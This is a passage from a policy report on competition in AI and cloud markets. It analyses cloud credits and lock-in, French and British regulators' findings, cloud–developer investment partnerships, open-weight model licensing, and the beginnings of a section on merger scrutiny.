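The incidence formula applies most directly to vouchers, since they use public money to increase demand in a commercial market. Computing is scarcer in India than in the United States, China or Europe, so supply may respond slowly there and sellers may keep much of the subsidy. But high prices would attract new suppliers over time, if the government lets them accept the vouchers. Nagar and Eaves considered the program to be at an early stage in August 2025, too soon to look for a change in market shares. Which suppliers the government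 approves will affect the outcome more than the size of the discount will. If small Indian cloud companies can take vouchers on the same terms as the hyperscalers, even a subsidy that sellers mostly keep could make the market less concentrated.

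## Cloud credits for start-ups

Amazon, Microsoft, Google and some smaller providers offer cloud credits to start-ups and present them as help for young firms. A firm can spend these credits only on the issuing company's services, whereas India's vouchers let a start-up choose among suppliers. Public programs sometimes distribute cloud credits, as the NAIRR pilot did, but the credits are commercial offers meant to win customers who haven't yet settled on a technology.

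Critics worry about lock-in, where a customer stays with a supplier because switching would cost more than it would save. If credits lock in the companies that will later spend the most, the largest cloud providers will grow at the expense of those that couldn't afford to match the offer.

### From application to expiry

Any new customer can get a small trial credit, which is enough to test a service but not to run a business on it. Aleinikov (2026), in *AWS Free Tier vs Google Cloud vs Azure*, lists up to $200 over six months from Amazon, $300 for 90 days from Google and $200 for 30 days from Microsoft.

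Start-up programs are far more generous, but companies have to apply, and the provider usually considers how much money they have raised and from whom. Cloudflare, which is much smaller than the hyperscalers, runs a *Startup Program* that gives $10,000 in credits to founders who have raised less than $1 million. Companies that have raised less than $5 million and have backing from an affiliated partner get $100,000. A well-connected founder can get up to $350,000, which is 35 times the most a founder without investors can get. The credits last a year.

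Once the provider accepts the start-up, it deducts each invoice from the credit until the balance runs out or expires. Until then, the start-up pays nothing for extra computing. It could rent plain servers and install a standard database, which would run equally well on another cloud, or it could use the provider's own managed database, which saves engineers' time. Replacing the managed database later means rewriting the parts of the program that use it, as France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, points out. A founder who was paying would weigh the price of the managed service against the risk of depending on it, but credits remove the price, and the risk is several years away.

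The Autorité de la concurrence's *Opinion 24-A-05 on the competitive functioning of the generative artificial intelligence sector* (2024) describes two further choices of this kind that AI start-ups face. The first is whether to build a model with the automated tools that some clouds offer. The customer can run the finished model only on that cloud and would have to recreate it from scratch to leave. The second is which chips to use. In 2024 Amazon offered start-ups up to $100,000 in credits, and up to $300,000 more if they used Amazon's own AI chips. Amazon's software for those chips does not work on other chips, so a start-up could get three quarters of the maximum credit only by making a choice that would make it harder to leave.

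When the credit expires, a start-up using $8,000 of computing a month has to start paying that amount itself. By then, its code, data and engineers' skills are all suited to that provider.

### The cost of leaving

Suppose a rival cloud would save the start-up S dollars a year, the start-up plans T years ahead, and moving costs M dollars in engineers' time, fees and disruption. It stays if

S × T < M

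A start-up that plans two years ahead and could save $30,000 a year by switching to a rival cloud provider would stay if migration cost $90,000, because switching would save only $60,000 over the two years. Its current provider could charge up to $45,000 a year more than the rival before switching became worthwhile.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Gain from moving | Cost of moving | Result |
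|---|---|---|---|
| None | $60,000 | $90,000 | Stays |
| The provider drops a $9,000 fee for moving data out | $60,000 | $81,000 | Stays |
| The start-up plans four years ahead | $120,000 | $90,000 | Moves |
| The rival offers a $40,000 credit | $100,000 | $90,000 | Moves |
| The start-up's computing use triples | $180,000 | $90,000 | Moves |

Regulators have paid most attention to egress fees, which providers charge for moving data out. In this example, those fees are a tenth of the cost of moving. Hogg and Bulla (2026) call removing them "benignly unproductive" in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to be Competitive*, and want lawmakers to address how hyperscalers bundle their products. That assessment is about right for a company that has built its product around a provider's database and AI tools, but too dismissive for one that mainly stores data, since the fees can be most of its cost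 of moving.

A rival cloud provider's credits can lock in a start-up, but they can also help it leave its current provider. Growth can also help it leave if it runs the same program for more users, though a company that adds features as it grows will usually raise its cost of moving.

Even a start-up that never leaves the provider that gave it credits may benefit overall. If it received $200,000 in credits and then overpaid by $30,000 a year, the overpayments would take almost seven years to exceed the credits, ignoring interest. The most likely losers are smaller cloud providers and, if those providers shrink or close, later customers.

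### What the French authority found

The Autorité de la concurrence's *Opinion 23-A-08 of 29 June 2023 on competition in the cloud sector* treats trial credits as harmless but start-up programs as a possible danger. In 2021 Amazon received 46 percent of French spending on cloud infrastructure and platforms, Microsoft 17 percent and Google 8 percent. The most generous programs offered up to $200,000 in credits over two years. The hyperscalers' offers were often similar, but up to ten times as large as those of smaller providers. Many smaller providers offered no credits or struggled to offer comparable ones to as many customers.

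Large cloud providers can give more credit partly because they have more unused capacity. A provider told the authority that the amount of credit a company can give depends on how much of its infrastructure is in use. If 5 percent of servers are idle at any time, a cloud with a million servers has 50,000 to lend at little cost, while one with 10,000 has 500.

The other reason is that a large provider can expect to earn its money back sooner. One hyperscaler said its programs generally pay for themselves within three years. Suppose a provider gives 100 start-ups credits that cost it $80,000 per start-up, or $8 million in all. If 20 of them become customers who each bring in $150,000 a year above running costs, the provider recovers its money in two years and eight months. A smaller competitor with the same running costs but fewer services to sell might keep only ten. It would then need more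 than five years to recover its money, and might not be able to borrow for that long.

In its legal analysis, the authority asked whether a competitor with equally low running costs could match the credits and still make a profit. It doubted that every provider could, and it noted that credits go further than an ordinary loyalty discount because the customer pays nothing. In an extreme case, credits from a dominant company might amount to predatory pricing, which is selling below cost to drive out competitors.

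Much of the evidence against the credits came from smaller providers, who would benefit from limits on credits. Large companies told the authority that credits hardly affected their choice of cloud, so the argument is mainly about start-ups, which spend little now but may spend a great deal later.

By the time of the authority's 2024 opinion, the offers to AI companies had grown. Google gave them up to $350,000 over two years, $150,000 more than the maximum for other start-ups, and Microsoft offered up to $150,000. The authority argued that start-ups were choosing a cloud for the size of its credit as well as for how well it would suit them in the long run. This is plausible, because training a model is so expensive.

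Neither opinion measured how many start-ups stayed after their credits ended, or estimated what market shares would have been without the programs. The effect on concentration depends on which providers lose customers. Based on worldwide shares for the third quarter of 2026, the HHI would rise by about 68 points if Google's program won it two percentage points of the market from many tiny providers, but fall by 32 if those points came from Amazon. Google has the smallest share of the three hyperscalers and made one of the largest offers in 2024, so the second case is a serious possibility.

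### France's one-year limit

France's SREN Law of May 21, 2024, limits cloud credits to one year and forbids providers to attach exclusivity clauses to them. Legislators left it to a government decree to define each type of credit, its maximum duration and the conditions for renewing it. The legislator Anne Le Hénanff, who proposed this in *Amendement no CS949* (2023), explained that the word "credit" covers very different offers.

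The government planned to issue the decree in November 2024. In the spring of 2025 the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, still listed it as pending. According to the same list, the one-year maximum includes renewals, so a provider can't grant a second year.

The ban on exclusivity is useful because it lets a start-up spend one company's credits while trying another's services. The time limit is less well targeted, since it doesn't cap the amount. A software start-up that uses $5,000 of computing a month could spend $120,000 of credit in two years but only $60,000 in one. An AI start-up can spend $350,000 in a year by renting 16 chips around the clock at $2.50 an hour each. The limit therefore does least to restrain credits for AI start-ups, the area where the authority thought the programs were growing fastest.

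In November 2025 the authority published a report (summarized in World Law Group's *Cloud Regulation in France*, 2026) on a related practice, cloud companies favoring their own services. One problem it identified is that some AI tools are available only on particular clouds. A start-up that needs such a tool has a reason to stay with that cloud even if it never received a credit.

### The British decision

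Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reached a different conclusion about credits after a longer investigation. The CMA's *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025) found that Microsoft and Amazon each had 30 to 40 percent of the market for basic cloud infrastructure in Britain and the European Economic Area in 2024, and Google had 5 to 10 percent. Microsoft and Amazon alone would contribute between 1,800 and 3,200 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) of market concentration. Both had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years.

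Fewer than 1 percent of customers switched provider each year. At that rate, at least 90 percent of a provider's current customers would still be with it in ten years, if none went out of business. Satisfied customers also stay, so a low switching rate doesn't prove lock-in, but the CMA did find obstacles to switching, including egress fees, incompatible services and staff who know only one cloud. Many customers thought switching wasn't worth it.

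The CMA concluded that competition was not working well because the market was concentrated, customers faced obstacles to switching, and Microsoft licensed its software on worse terms to customers who used it on Amazon's or Google's cloud. It accepted that credits could hurt smaller providers unable to match them, but it did not consider that they were harming competition "at present". It said they might do so later if their value grew or their scope changed.

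The two authorities disagree less than they appear to. The French authority was giving an opinion on a whole sector, so it could warn about a risk without showing that any harm had occurred. The CMA had to decide which features of the market were already harming competition, because those findings would justify remedies. A practice that affects a small group of young companies can be a reasonable concern for the French authority without meeting the CMA's standard.

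The French authority and the CMA also gave different weight to the future. The French authority stressed that credits go to firms with high potential for growth, so current spending understates how much the credits matter. The CMA was judging a market in which British customers spent £10.5 billion in 2024. If 1,000 start-ups each received £100,000 of credits a year, the total would be £100 million, or about 1 percent of that spending. Both views are defensible, and only a study that followed start-ups for several years could show which is right.

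The CMA's condition about growing value matters more now than it did in 2025. Some early-stage start-ups receive more than $3 million in cloud and AI model credits, according to 金融界's *为争夺初创企业客户，美国OpenAI、Anthropic等提供免费算力额度* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI and Anthropic now give credits for their own models and compete for companies in the start-up program Y Combinator. The $3 million isn't comparable with the French authority's $200,000, because it is the total of offers from several companies. A start-up with credits at three clouds may also be less dependent on any one of them. But a provider that can't offer even $100,000 in credits is further behind than before.

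In its July 2025 decision, the CMA's investigation group recommended that the agency consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", a designation that would let it impose binding rules on them. *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that on March 31, 2026, the CMA's board instead accepted voluntary commitments from both companies to remove or reduce egress fees and make it easier to run software across several clouds. The board planned to review progress after six months. It also decided to open a nine-month investigation in May into whether Microsoft should have the designation for its business software, including its built-in AI assistants.

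Critics complained that voluntary commitments are vague and hard to enforce. Some also questioned the CMA's independence because its chair, Doug Gurr, used to work for Amazon, though he took no part in the decision. The CMA replied that commitments bring results sooner. Several of the commitments repeat what European law already requires, so they probably cost the two companies little extra. They cover leaving a cloud, not the credits that bring start-ups to it. In the lock-in example, they would reduce the $90,000 cost of moving, and a large enough reduction would make the credits matter less.

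### When the cloud company is also the investor

The largest AI developers received something far bigger than credits. In January 2025 the staff of the U.S. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reported on three partnerships between cloud companies and developers, using internal documents that the companies had to hand over. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) gives these publicly reported amounts:

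| Partnership | Investment | Developer's promised spending on the investor's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

The staff called this "circular spending", because much of the investor's money comes back as revenue. Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion and the developer must spend all of it on that company's cloud. If the computing costs $2.4 billion to provide, the cloud company has paid $2.4 billion for a stake that would cost an ordinary investor $4 billion. It can therefore outbid investors who have only cash. This advantage disappears when chips are scarce, because the cloud company could have sold the computing to someone else for $4 billion.

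One cloud company also noted in internal documents that it stood to lose little, because it could rent the data centers to other customers or use them itself if the developer failed. Another company ranked the chance to win a large cloud contract first among its reasons for investing.

Some contracts included exclusive rights as well as spending commitments. Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider. At least one developer couldn't release a new model on its own service before releasing it on its partner's cloud, so it couldn't attract direct customers with a better product. Switching clouds was also slow. OpenAI agreed to transfer its work to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest the move was still under way 17 months later.

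The staff worried that developers might find it too expensive to change clouds, that rival clouds might lose access to some of the largest customers, and that other AI start-ups might be unable to get chips. Some evidence supports the last concern. In 2023 one of the cloud companies wrote that it couldn't serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods and couldn't sign long contracts. But chips were scarce everywhere that year, and the document doesn't show how much of the shortage came from the partnerships.

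Two of the five commissioners objected to this part of the report. Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak voted to publish the findings about the contracts but called the section on the contracts' possible effects speculation (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). The study had taken less than a year and covered only five companies, and the staff wrote that analyzing the effect on competition was beyond its scope. Ferguson also thought that AI might be the most serious challenge yet to the large technology companies, and that the FTC should avoid stifling it while making sure those companies didn't control the challengers.

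Ferguson was right that the report doesn't show harm to competition. It has no data from rival clouds or from developers outside the partnerships, so it can't be used to determine what either would have done if the partnerships hadn't existed. The contract terms are still good evidence of how a partnership could tie a developer to one cloud, but whether it did so for long depends on what happened afterward.

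### How the partnerships loosened

Microsoft loosened its exclusivity within days of the FTC's report, agreeing that OpenAI could use other clouds for new capacity if Microsoft had the first chance to supply it. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up that right too. In the same agreement OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft kept a stake of about 27 percent. In early November OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. Later that month Anthropic, which Amazon and Google had financed, agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, and Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic.

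OpenAI also went to suppliers outside the three hyperscalers. By the end of 2025 it had contracts worth about $22 billion with CoreWeave and a reported $300 billion with Oracle. OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft, Amazon, CoreWeave and Oracle are worth $610 billion, of which Microsoft and Amazon would receive 47 percent. That is less than the three hyperscalers' 61 percent share of the cloud market, so spending in these proportions would lower that share. The 47 percent figure is rough because the contracts cover different periods and OpenAI may never spend all of the money.

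Anthropic has stayed closer to the hyperscalers, though in November 2025 it announced $50 billion of data centers to be built with a smaller company, Fluidstack. Google and Amazon both invested in Anthropic early, but in the year to the third quarter of 2026, Google gained share in the cloud market and Amazon lost it. Owning part of a successful developer evidently didn't guarantee Amazon a growing share.

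The growth of OpenAI and Anthropic weakens the claim that the partnerships entrenched the investors. The investments probably reduced concentration among model developers. Google and Microsoft would have had fewer strong competitors if the two start-ups had been unable to pay for frontier training, and other investors might not have provided as much money as early. In cloud computing, the early contracts reserved two very large customers for their investors. This plausibly increased concentration for a time, but nobody has measured the effect.

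However, the HHI is based on market shares and does not account for who owns the companies. Microsoft profits from its stake in OpenAI even when OpenAI rents computing power from Oracle, and by the end of 2025 Microsoft had also agreed to invest in Anthropic. If the same few companies own large parts of several competing developers, they may have less reason to want those developers to compete hard.

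OpenAI and Anthropic are also poor guides to what happens to an ordinary start-up. OpenAI needed more computing than Microsoft alone was supplying, and it was important enough to renegotiate its contract. When a developer spends billions a year, saving even a small percentage by using a second cloud can pay for a large team of engineers to handle the move. A small percentage saved on a $300,000 bill would not cover a $90,000 migration, and the French authority proposed monitoring the credits for companies of that size.

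## Free release of model weights

Cloud credits tie a start-up to the company that grants them, but a free model doesn't have to. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, subject to its license. A start-up can run such a model on Amazon's servers this year and a smaller company's next year.

Supporters therefore see open weights as a remedy for concentration. Critics argue that some of the industry's largest companies give models away because free models help them sell something else. The evidence so far favors the supporters on competition among developers. The critics have a better case about chips, though nobody appears to have measured that effect.

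### The main releases

Meta gave its first Llama models to researchers in February 2023 and released Llama 2 for commercial use that July. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in an open letter a year later that the company didn't want to depend on a competitor's closed system and that its business didn't rely on selling access to models.

DeepSeek's R1 followed in January 2025. It cost $2.19 per million output tokens (a token is roughly a word), while OpenAI charged $60 for its reasoning model o1-preview, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026). Alibaba, a Chinese retail and cloud company, had been releasing its Qwen models since 2023. In August 2025 OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models, its first open language models in six years. According to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, Qwen 3.6 and gpt-oss both have the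 Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone use, change and sell them.

| Model | Releaser's declared aim | Main license limits |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 2 | Avoid dependence on competitors' closed systems | Companies with over 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission |
| DeepSeek's R1 | Earn respect and attract talented researchers | Almost none |
| Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 | Make Qwen the Android of the AI era | Almost none |
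| OpenAI's gpt-oss | Let the world build on American models with democratic values | Almost none |
| Meta's Muse Spark Open | Give everyone access to the best models | Larger paid hosts need an agreement with Meta |

In between, Meta departed from its earlier strategy by launching Muse Spark as a closed model on April 8, 2026, as Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) reported. Few people could use it outside Meta's own products, according to Fortune (2026). Zuckerberg promised that some later Muse models would be open. Meta released a small one, Muse Glimmer, in August and the weights of a large one, Muse Spark Open, on October 15.

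Developers can adapt Muse Spark Open or build it into their own software for free under its license. A company that sells it as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its revenue over 12 months exceeds $20 million, according to Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, gives the limit as $20 million a month, which would exempt many more hosts. The license also forbids military uses.

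### Why a company gives a model away

The programmer Joel Spolsky had already described this business strategy in 2002, in his essay *Strategy Letter V*. Complements are products that customers buy together, such as cars and fuel. When fuel gets cheaper, people buy more cars, so a carmaker wants fuel to be as cheap as possible. Spolsky used this to explain why IBM, which was becoming a consulting company, supported software that anyone could get for free.

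Suppose a bank will pay up to $100 a day for a service that needs both a developer's model and a cloud company's computing. If the developer charges $60 for the model, the cloud company can charge at most $40, but if the model is free, it can charge up to $100. Competition between cloud companies may keep the price of computing near cost, but even then more customers will find the service worth buying, so the cloud companies will sell more computing.

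Nvidia has the clearest motive of this kind. It is expanding its Nemotron family of open models, hoping to raise demand for its chips and software, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Alibaba has a similar motive because it rents out computing. Meta's motive is less obvious because it earned its money from advertising, but free models brought it help from outside developers and made it harder for a competitor to control a technology Meta needed.

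David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West applied this reasoning to concentration in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, a 2024 article in Nature. They accepted that outsiders can inspect and adapt open models, but argued that openness alone doesn't spread power because a few large companies still control the computing, data and tools that developers need. Meta, for example, created PyTorch, free software that most AI researchers use to build models. When outsiders adopt it, Meta can use their improvements and hire people who already know its tools.

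A free model can also hurt small developers that sell models. Suppose a start-up spends $50 million on training and a large company then gives away a model that is just as good. Customers will pay the start-up little more than the cost of running its model, so it can't recover the $50 million. The large company can cover its own costs with revenue from advertising or cloud computing.

Share prices in July 2026 seem to fit this argument. When the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, an open model close to the frontier, two smaller Chinese developers, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, lost 35 and 17 percent of their market value within two days. Alibaba lost 0.7 percent and the phone maker Xiaomi gained 3.9 percent. According to Taboga, the difference arose because Alibaba and Xiaomi can make money from AI through their other products and customers, while Zhipu and MiniMax mainly sell models.

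This is weak evidence that free models destroy small rivals. Taboga warns that other news affected prices on the same days, including a fall in semiconductor stocks and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Moonshot also charged more for K3 than Zhipu did for GLM-5.2 ($15 per million output tokens, compared with $4.40), so K3 threatened Zhipu mainly by being better. And Moonshot is a start-up, not an incumbent with profits from another business.

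### The July 2026 letter

On July 24, 2026, a group of companies published a letter defending open weights, which appears on Microsoft's page *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories argued that start-ups and universities can build on an open model without paying to train one, that competition then spreads to cloud services, chips and applications, and that customers avoid depending on a single provider. They acknowledged that a developer can't recall released weights, but thought restrictions would be the wrong response.

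More than 270 organizations had signed by August 3. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta were among the first, and Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Anthropic, which sells closed models, didn't sign.

The signatories include all three hyperscalers and the chip companies Nvidia, AMD and Intel, which is some evidence that open weights don't threaten the largest companies. The State of AI, a news site, points out that thousands of companies running their own models would buy many more chips than five large model providers. But the signatories also include Together AI, Fireworks AI and other small firms whose business is running open models for customers. Nvidia and Together AI can both gain from the same release, and a gain for Nvidia is a backfire only if its share of the chip market also rises.

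The letter's strongest argument is about independence. A closed provider can raise its price or withdraw a model that a start-up's product depends on. A start-up with its own copy of an open model can move to another host or keep using the old version. Even a start-up that never moves benefits, because its ability to leave limits what its host can charge.

### Use, price and revenue

The best data on competition between open and closed models come from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) used these data to estimate that closed models have 80 percent of usage but nearly all of the revenue. They also found that open models cost about 84 percent less and usually matched the leading closed models on benchmarks within three to six months.

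The gap between the usage and revenue shares follows from the prices. If closed models have a share c of all tokens and cost r times as much as open ones, then

closed models' share of revenue = c × r/(c × r + 1 − c)

With c at 0.8 and r at 6, the result is 4.8/5, or 96 percent.

Open models' share of tokens on OpenRouter held steady at around 22 to 25 percent for most of 2025, according to the investor Tunguz (2025), but Tunguz later reported that it had reached 69.1 percent by June 2026. If closed models still cost six times as much, their 30.9 percent of tokens would bring them 73 percent of revenue, or 57 percent if they cost only three times as much. The lower figure may be more accurate, since K3's output price is half that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

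This is a large shift, but OpenRouter handled just under 1 percent of the market in Nagle and Yue's study. If closed models had kept 80 percent of use everywhere else, their overall share would have fallen only to 79.5 percent. Developers on OpenRouter can also switch models with little technical effort, as Lisk (2026) notes, so they probably respond to a good new model sooner than a bank that has built one provider into its software. On the other hand, OpenRouter can't record how companies use open models on their own machines.

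Open and closed models are also used for different work. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, concluded that closed models are used for high-value tasks, while open ones handle large volumes of cheaper work. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a similar division in a test of difficult science questions, where open models gave the best results at low and middle cost but closed ones made the fewest errors. The leading closed developers can therefore still keep the highest-paying customers after losing most of the tokens.

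Some customers keep using a closed model even when an open one is cheaper and does better on benchmarks. Nagle and Yue estimated that switching in all such cases would save customers $24.8 billion a year across the market. That is probably too high, because customers may have good reasons to pay more, such as reliable support or distrust of a foreign developer, which the researchers acknowledge they couldn't measure. Still, the finding shows that a low price isn't enough to win customers from an incumbent.

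Even so, free release has most likely left the model layer less concentrated than it would otherwise have been. Without open models, much of the work people do with them would have gone to the few closed developers. Open models also compete with one another. DeepSeek had nearly 80 percent of open-model use early in 2025 and lost much of that lead within the year, according to Tunguz (2025).

### Who runs open models for pay

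Running a large model is expensive even when its weights are free to download. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even if each takes half a byte, the weights fill 1,400 gigabytes, which requires 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At $2.50 per chip-hour, those chips cost about $394,000 a year, enough to buy 26 billion output tokens at Moonshot's own price. A start-up that needs fewer tokens than that a year should usually pay a host to run the model.

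Muse Spark Open is easier to run at home. It has 816 billion parameters and fits on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

More than ten companies were soon hosting K3, including Together AI, Fireworks, DigitalOcean and Baseten, according to Wallstreetcn's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*. Many of them run it on their own chips rather than just reselling Moonshot's service. Smaller cloud companies can therefore sell a model near the frontier on much the same terms as Amazon, an opportunity closed developers rarely give them.

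Competition between hosts normally pushes the price of an open model toward the cost of running it, but this happened less with K3. Willison (2026) found seven hosts for the model on OpenRouter in late July, most charging Moonshot's own input price of $3 per million tokens. Wallstreetcn found no evidence that Moonshot had fixed the price.

K3's license may be part of the explanation. It requires a host to reach an agreement with Moonshot if the host and its affiliates have more than $20 million in revenue over 12 months. Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30 percent of what they earned from K3, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026). On September 21, Amazon added K3 to Bedrock, its service for renting access to models, under a revenue-sharing deal, according to 吕's *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地*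 (2026).

A share of this kind raises the lowest price a host can afford to charge:

lowest price = running cost/(1 − Moonshot's share)

If producing a million tokens costs $8, a host that pays nothing to Moonshot can break even by charging $8, while one that pays 30 percent of its revenue has to charge at least $11.43. The weights are still open, but the model is no longer free for larger hosts. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) treats openness and the license fee as separate choices for this reason.

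The threshold spares the smallest hosts, but a host whose revenue grows from $19 million to $21 million, all of it from K3, could suddenly owe $6.3 million a year. Hyperscalers passed the threshold long ago, so they don't face this jump. Like the cutoffs in laws that exempt small firms, it discourages a mid-sized company from growing just as the company starts to matter to the market leaders.

Large clouds are also still the main way to reach business customers, according to Outlook Business, so Amazon and Microsoft may sell much of the computing for open models. Nobody seems to have published market shares for the companies that host these models. Open weights probably reduce concentration among cloud companies a little, because the most likely alternative is a closed model that only a few clouds can sell. Stricter licenses would weaken this effect.

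### Counting derivatives

Supporters often measure the success of an open model by its derivatives, the models that other people make by adapting it. Qwen has more than 150,000. The website Hugging Face hosts over 200,000 models that generate text, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026).

The count shows that many people outside Alibaba have worked with its models, but it doesn't measure how many of the derivatives anyone uses. One person can upload dozens of experiments in a week, and a copy of Qwen compressed to fit on a laptop may count as much as a medical model that a hundred hospitals rely on. The count also omits models that companies adapt privately.

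The number of derivatives is also poor evidence about concentration, because it doesn't show where they run or who earns money from them. A thousand derivatives would strengthen Alibaba if they ran on its cloud, but would take business from the hyperscalers if they ran on the clouds of small European companies. Counting derivatives can't replace studies of the economic effects of open-weight models, and *Beyond the Binary* found few of those.

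### Chips

The critics' argument is most plausible for chips, because every model needs them to run. The venture capital firm Wing estimates in *Kimi* (2026) that closed developers keep more than 80 percent of their revenue as gross profit, while hosts of open models keep 40 to 45 percent. It concludes that a complete shift to open models would move about $90 billion a year in profit from model developers to computing and hosting by 2030.

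Most of that money would go to customers. Suppose a task needs $20 of computing. A closed developer with an 80 percent margin charges $100 and keeps $80, while a host with a 42.5 percent margin charges about $35 and keeps about $15. The customer saves about $65, and spending on computing stays at $20.

Chip companies gain only if lower prices lead customers to use more AI. If the customer still spends $100, it can buy almost three times as many tasks, and spending on computing rises from $20 to $57.50.

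Evidence on how customers respond to lower prices is mixed. In *State of AI*, models that cost 10 percent less were used only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more. That figure compares different models at one time, so it is weak evidence of what happens when prices fall across the whole market. In the year and a half after R1's release, the use of both open and closed models grew and demand for AI chips didn't fall, as Taboga notes, although the investors who sold Nvidia's shares after the release had expected cheap models to reduce that demand. Many other things raised demand in that period, so R1's contribution is unknown.

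More demand for chips also doesn't have to raise Nvidia's market share. A customer who leaves Google for an open model on Nvidia's chips does raise it, because Google can run its closed models on its own chips. But open weights also give Nvidia's competitors models to run on their chips. The chip designers Groq and Cerebras both host open models, and Zhipu trained its open model GLM-5 entirely on Huawei's chips, according to AI Central. Releasing weights could therefore increase concentration among chipmakers, but this is unproven.

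### China and the United States

Open weights have changed which country leads more clearly than they have changed concentration among countries. Wing estimates that American laboratories' share of tokens on OpenRouter fell from about 70 to about 30 percent in a year. If Chinese developers had all the rest, an HHI calculated by country would be 70² + 30², or 5,800, before and after the change. Developers in other countries have some of the rest, so the true figures are a little lower.

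By Lambert's count, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one without the American releases of October 2026. American export controls may have contributed to this lead. An expert told Scientific American, for *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, that Chinese laboratories can't buy enough advanced chips to serve every customer themselves, and that releasing weights lets them use computing that foreign hosts have already paid for. Moonshot temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers after K3's launch because it couldn't meet demand.

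When an American company pays Together AI to run K3, a Chinese developer gains influence and perhaps a share of the revenue, while an American host and probably an American chip company earn most of the money. A firm in Brazil or France can choose between American and Chinese models and run either kind on a local cloud, if one has enough chips.

The license agreements make this choice less secure. If the United States put Moonshot on a sanctions list, American hosts could no longer do business with it, and Interconnected points out that a hosting contract clearly counts as business. Under a license without fees, a host could download the weights without dealing with the developer.

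### When a developer stops releasing weights

A downloaded model keeps working after its developer stops releasing new ones. Companies that had built products on Llama could keep running them after April 2026, whereas a closed provider's customers have to switch when it retires a model. But in June the best open models were already about four months behind the closed frontier, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI cited by AI Central, and a company that kept the same model for a year would notice it falling further behind.

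Moving to another open model costs less than starting again. Suppose a company has spent $200,000 on adapting Llama to medical records, half of it on preparing the data and writing tests. It can reuse the data and tests with Qwen, so the move costs about $100,000. That cost is still enough to keep some companies on an aging model.

Meta's change of course fits the theory of complements fairly well. Meta could give Llama away while it didn't sell models. In July 2026 it began charging developers for model access for the first time, with Muse Spark (Quartz, 2026), so a free version would now compete with its own product. When Meta released weights again, it required larger hosts to negotiate with it and kept its strongest models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, closed. A host with $50 million in revenue that had offered Llama without paying Meta now needs an agreement to offer its successor.

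When a developer stops releasing its models, those who relied on them lose less if others are still releasing good ones. Plenty of good open models were available between April and October 2026, but the best were Chinese. An American start-up that couldn't use those, because of its customers' rules or a future ban, had much weaker choices. In Meta's own comparison, the open models from Thinking Machines and Nvidia scored 31 and 27 on a test of work by AI agents, about half of what Muse Spark Open later scored. Until October, that start-up's best alternative was to buy access to a closed model.

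## Merger scrutiny and deals that hire a start-up's staff

Merger control exists to stop companies from gaining market power by buying competitors. Critics argue that it backfired in AI because, when authorities began to examine purchases of start-ups more strictly, the largest technology companies instead hired staff from start-ups and licensed the start-ups' technology.

Companies probably structured some of these deals to avoid merger review, but that alone would show only that merger control failed to prevent concentration, not that it increased concentration.

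### Why authorities tightened merger control

In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to notify the government before a large purchase of "assets or stock" (Mintz, *AI Acquihires Under Fire*, 2026). They must then wait while the authorities decide whether to object.

Authorities traditionally start with market shares. If a company with a share of a percent buys one with a share of b percent, the HHI rises by

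(a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab

When a company with 40 percent of a market buys one with 2 percent, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration rises by 160 points. If the company buys a start-up with no sales, the index doesn't change, even if the start-up would have become its main competitor in five years. Instagram was a photo-sharing service that complemented Facebook's social network, but it might have grown into a rival if Facebook hadn't bought it.

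The number of such purchases worried regulators too. In *Antitrust Enforcement and the Redirection of Platform M&A Strategy*, Cheng, Sokol and Cennamo (2026) report that Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft bought more than 800 software start-ups between 2001 and 2022. They date the tougher enforcement from about 2017. Engine makes the start-ups' case against that enforcement in *The new “exit,” how policy choices led us here*, complaining that American officials later made merger filings slower and more expensive and challenged deals on novel legal grounds.

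### Microsoft and Inflection

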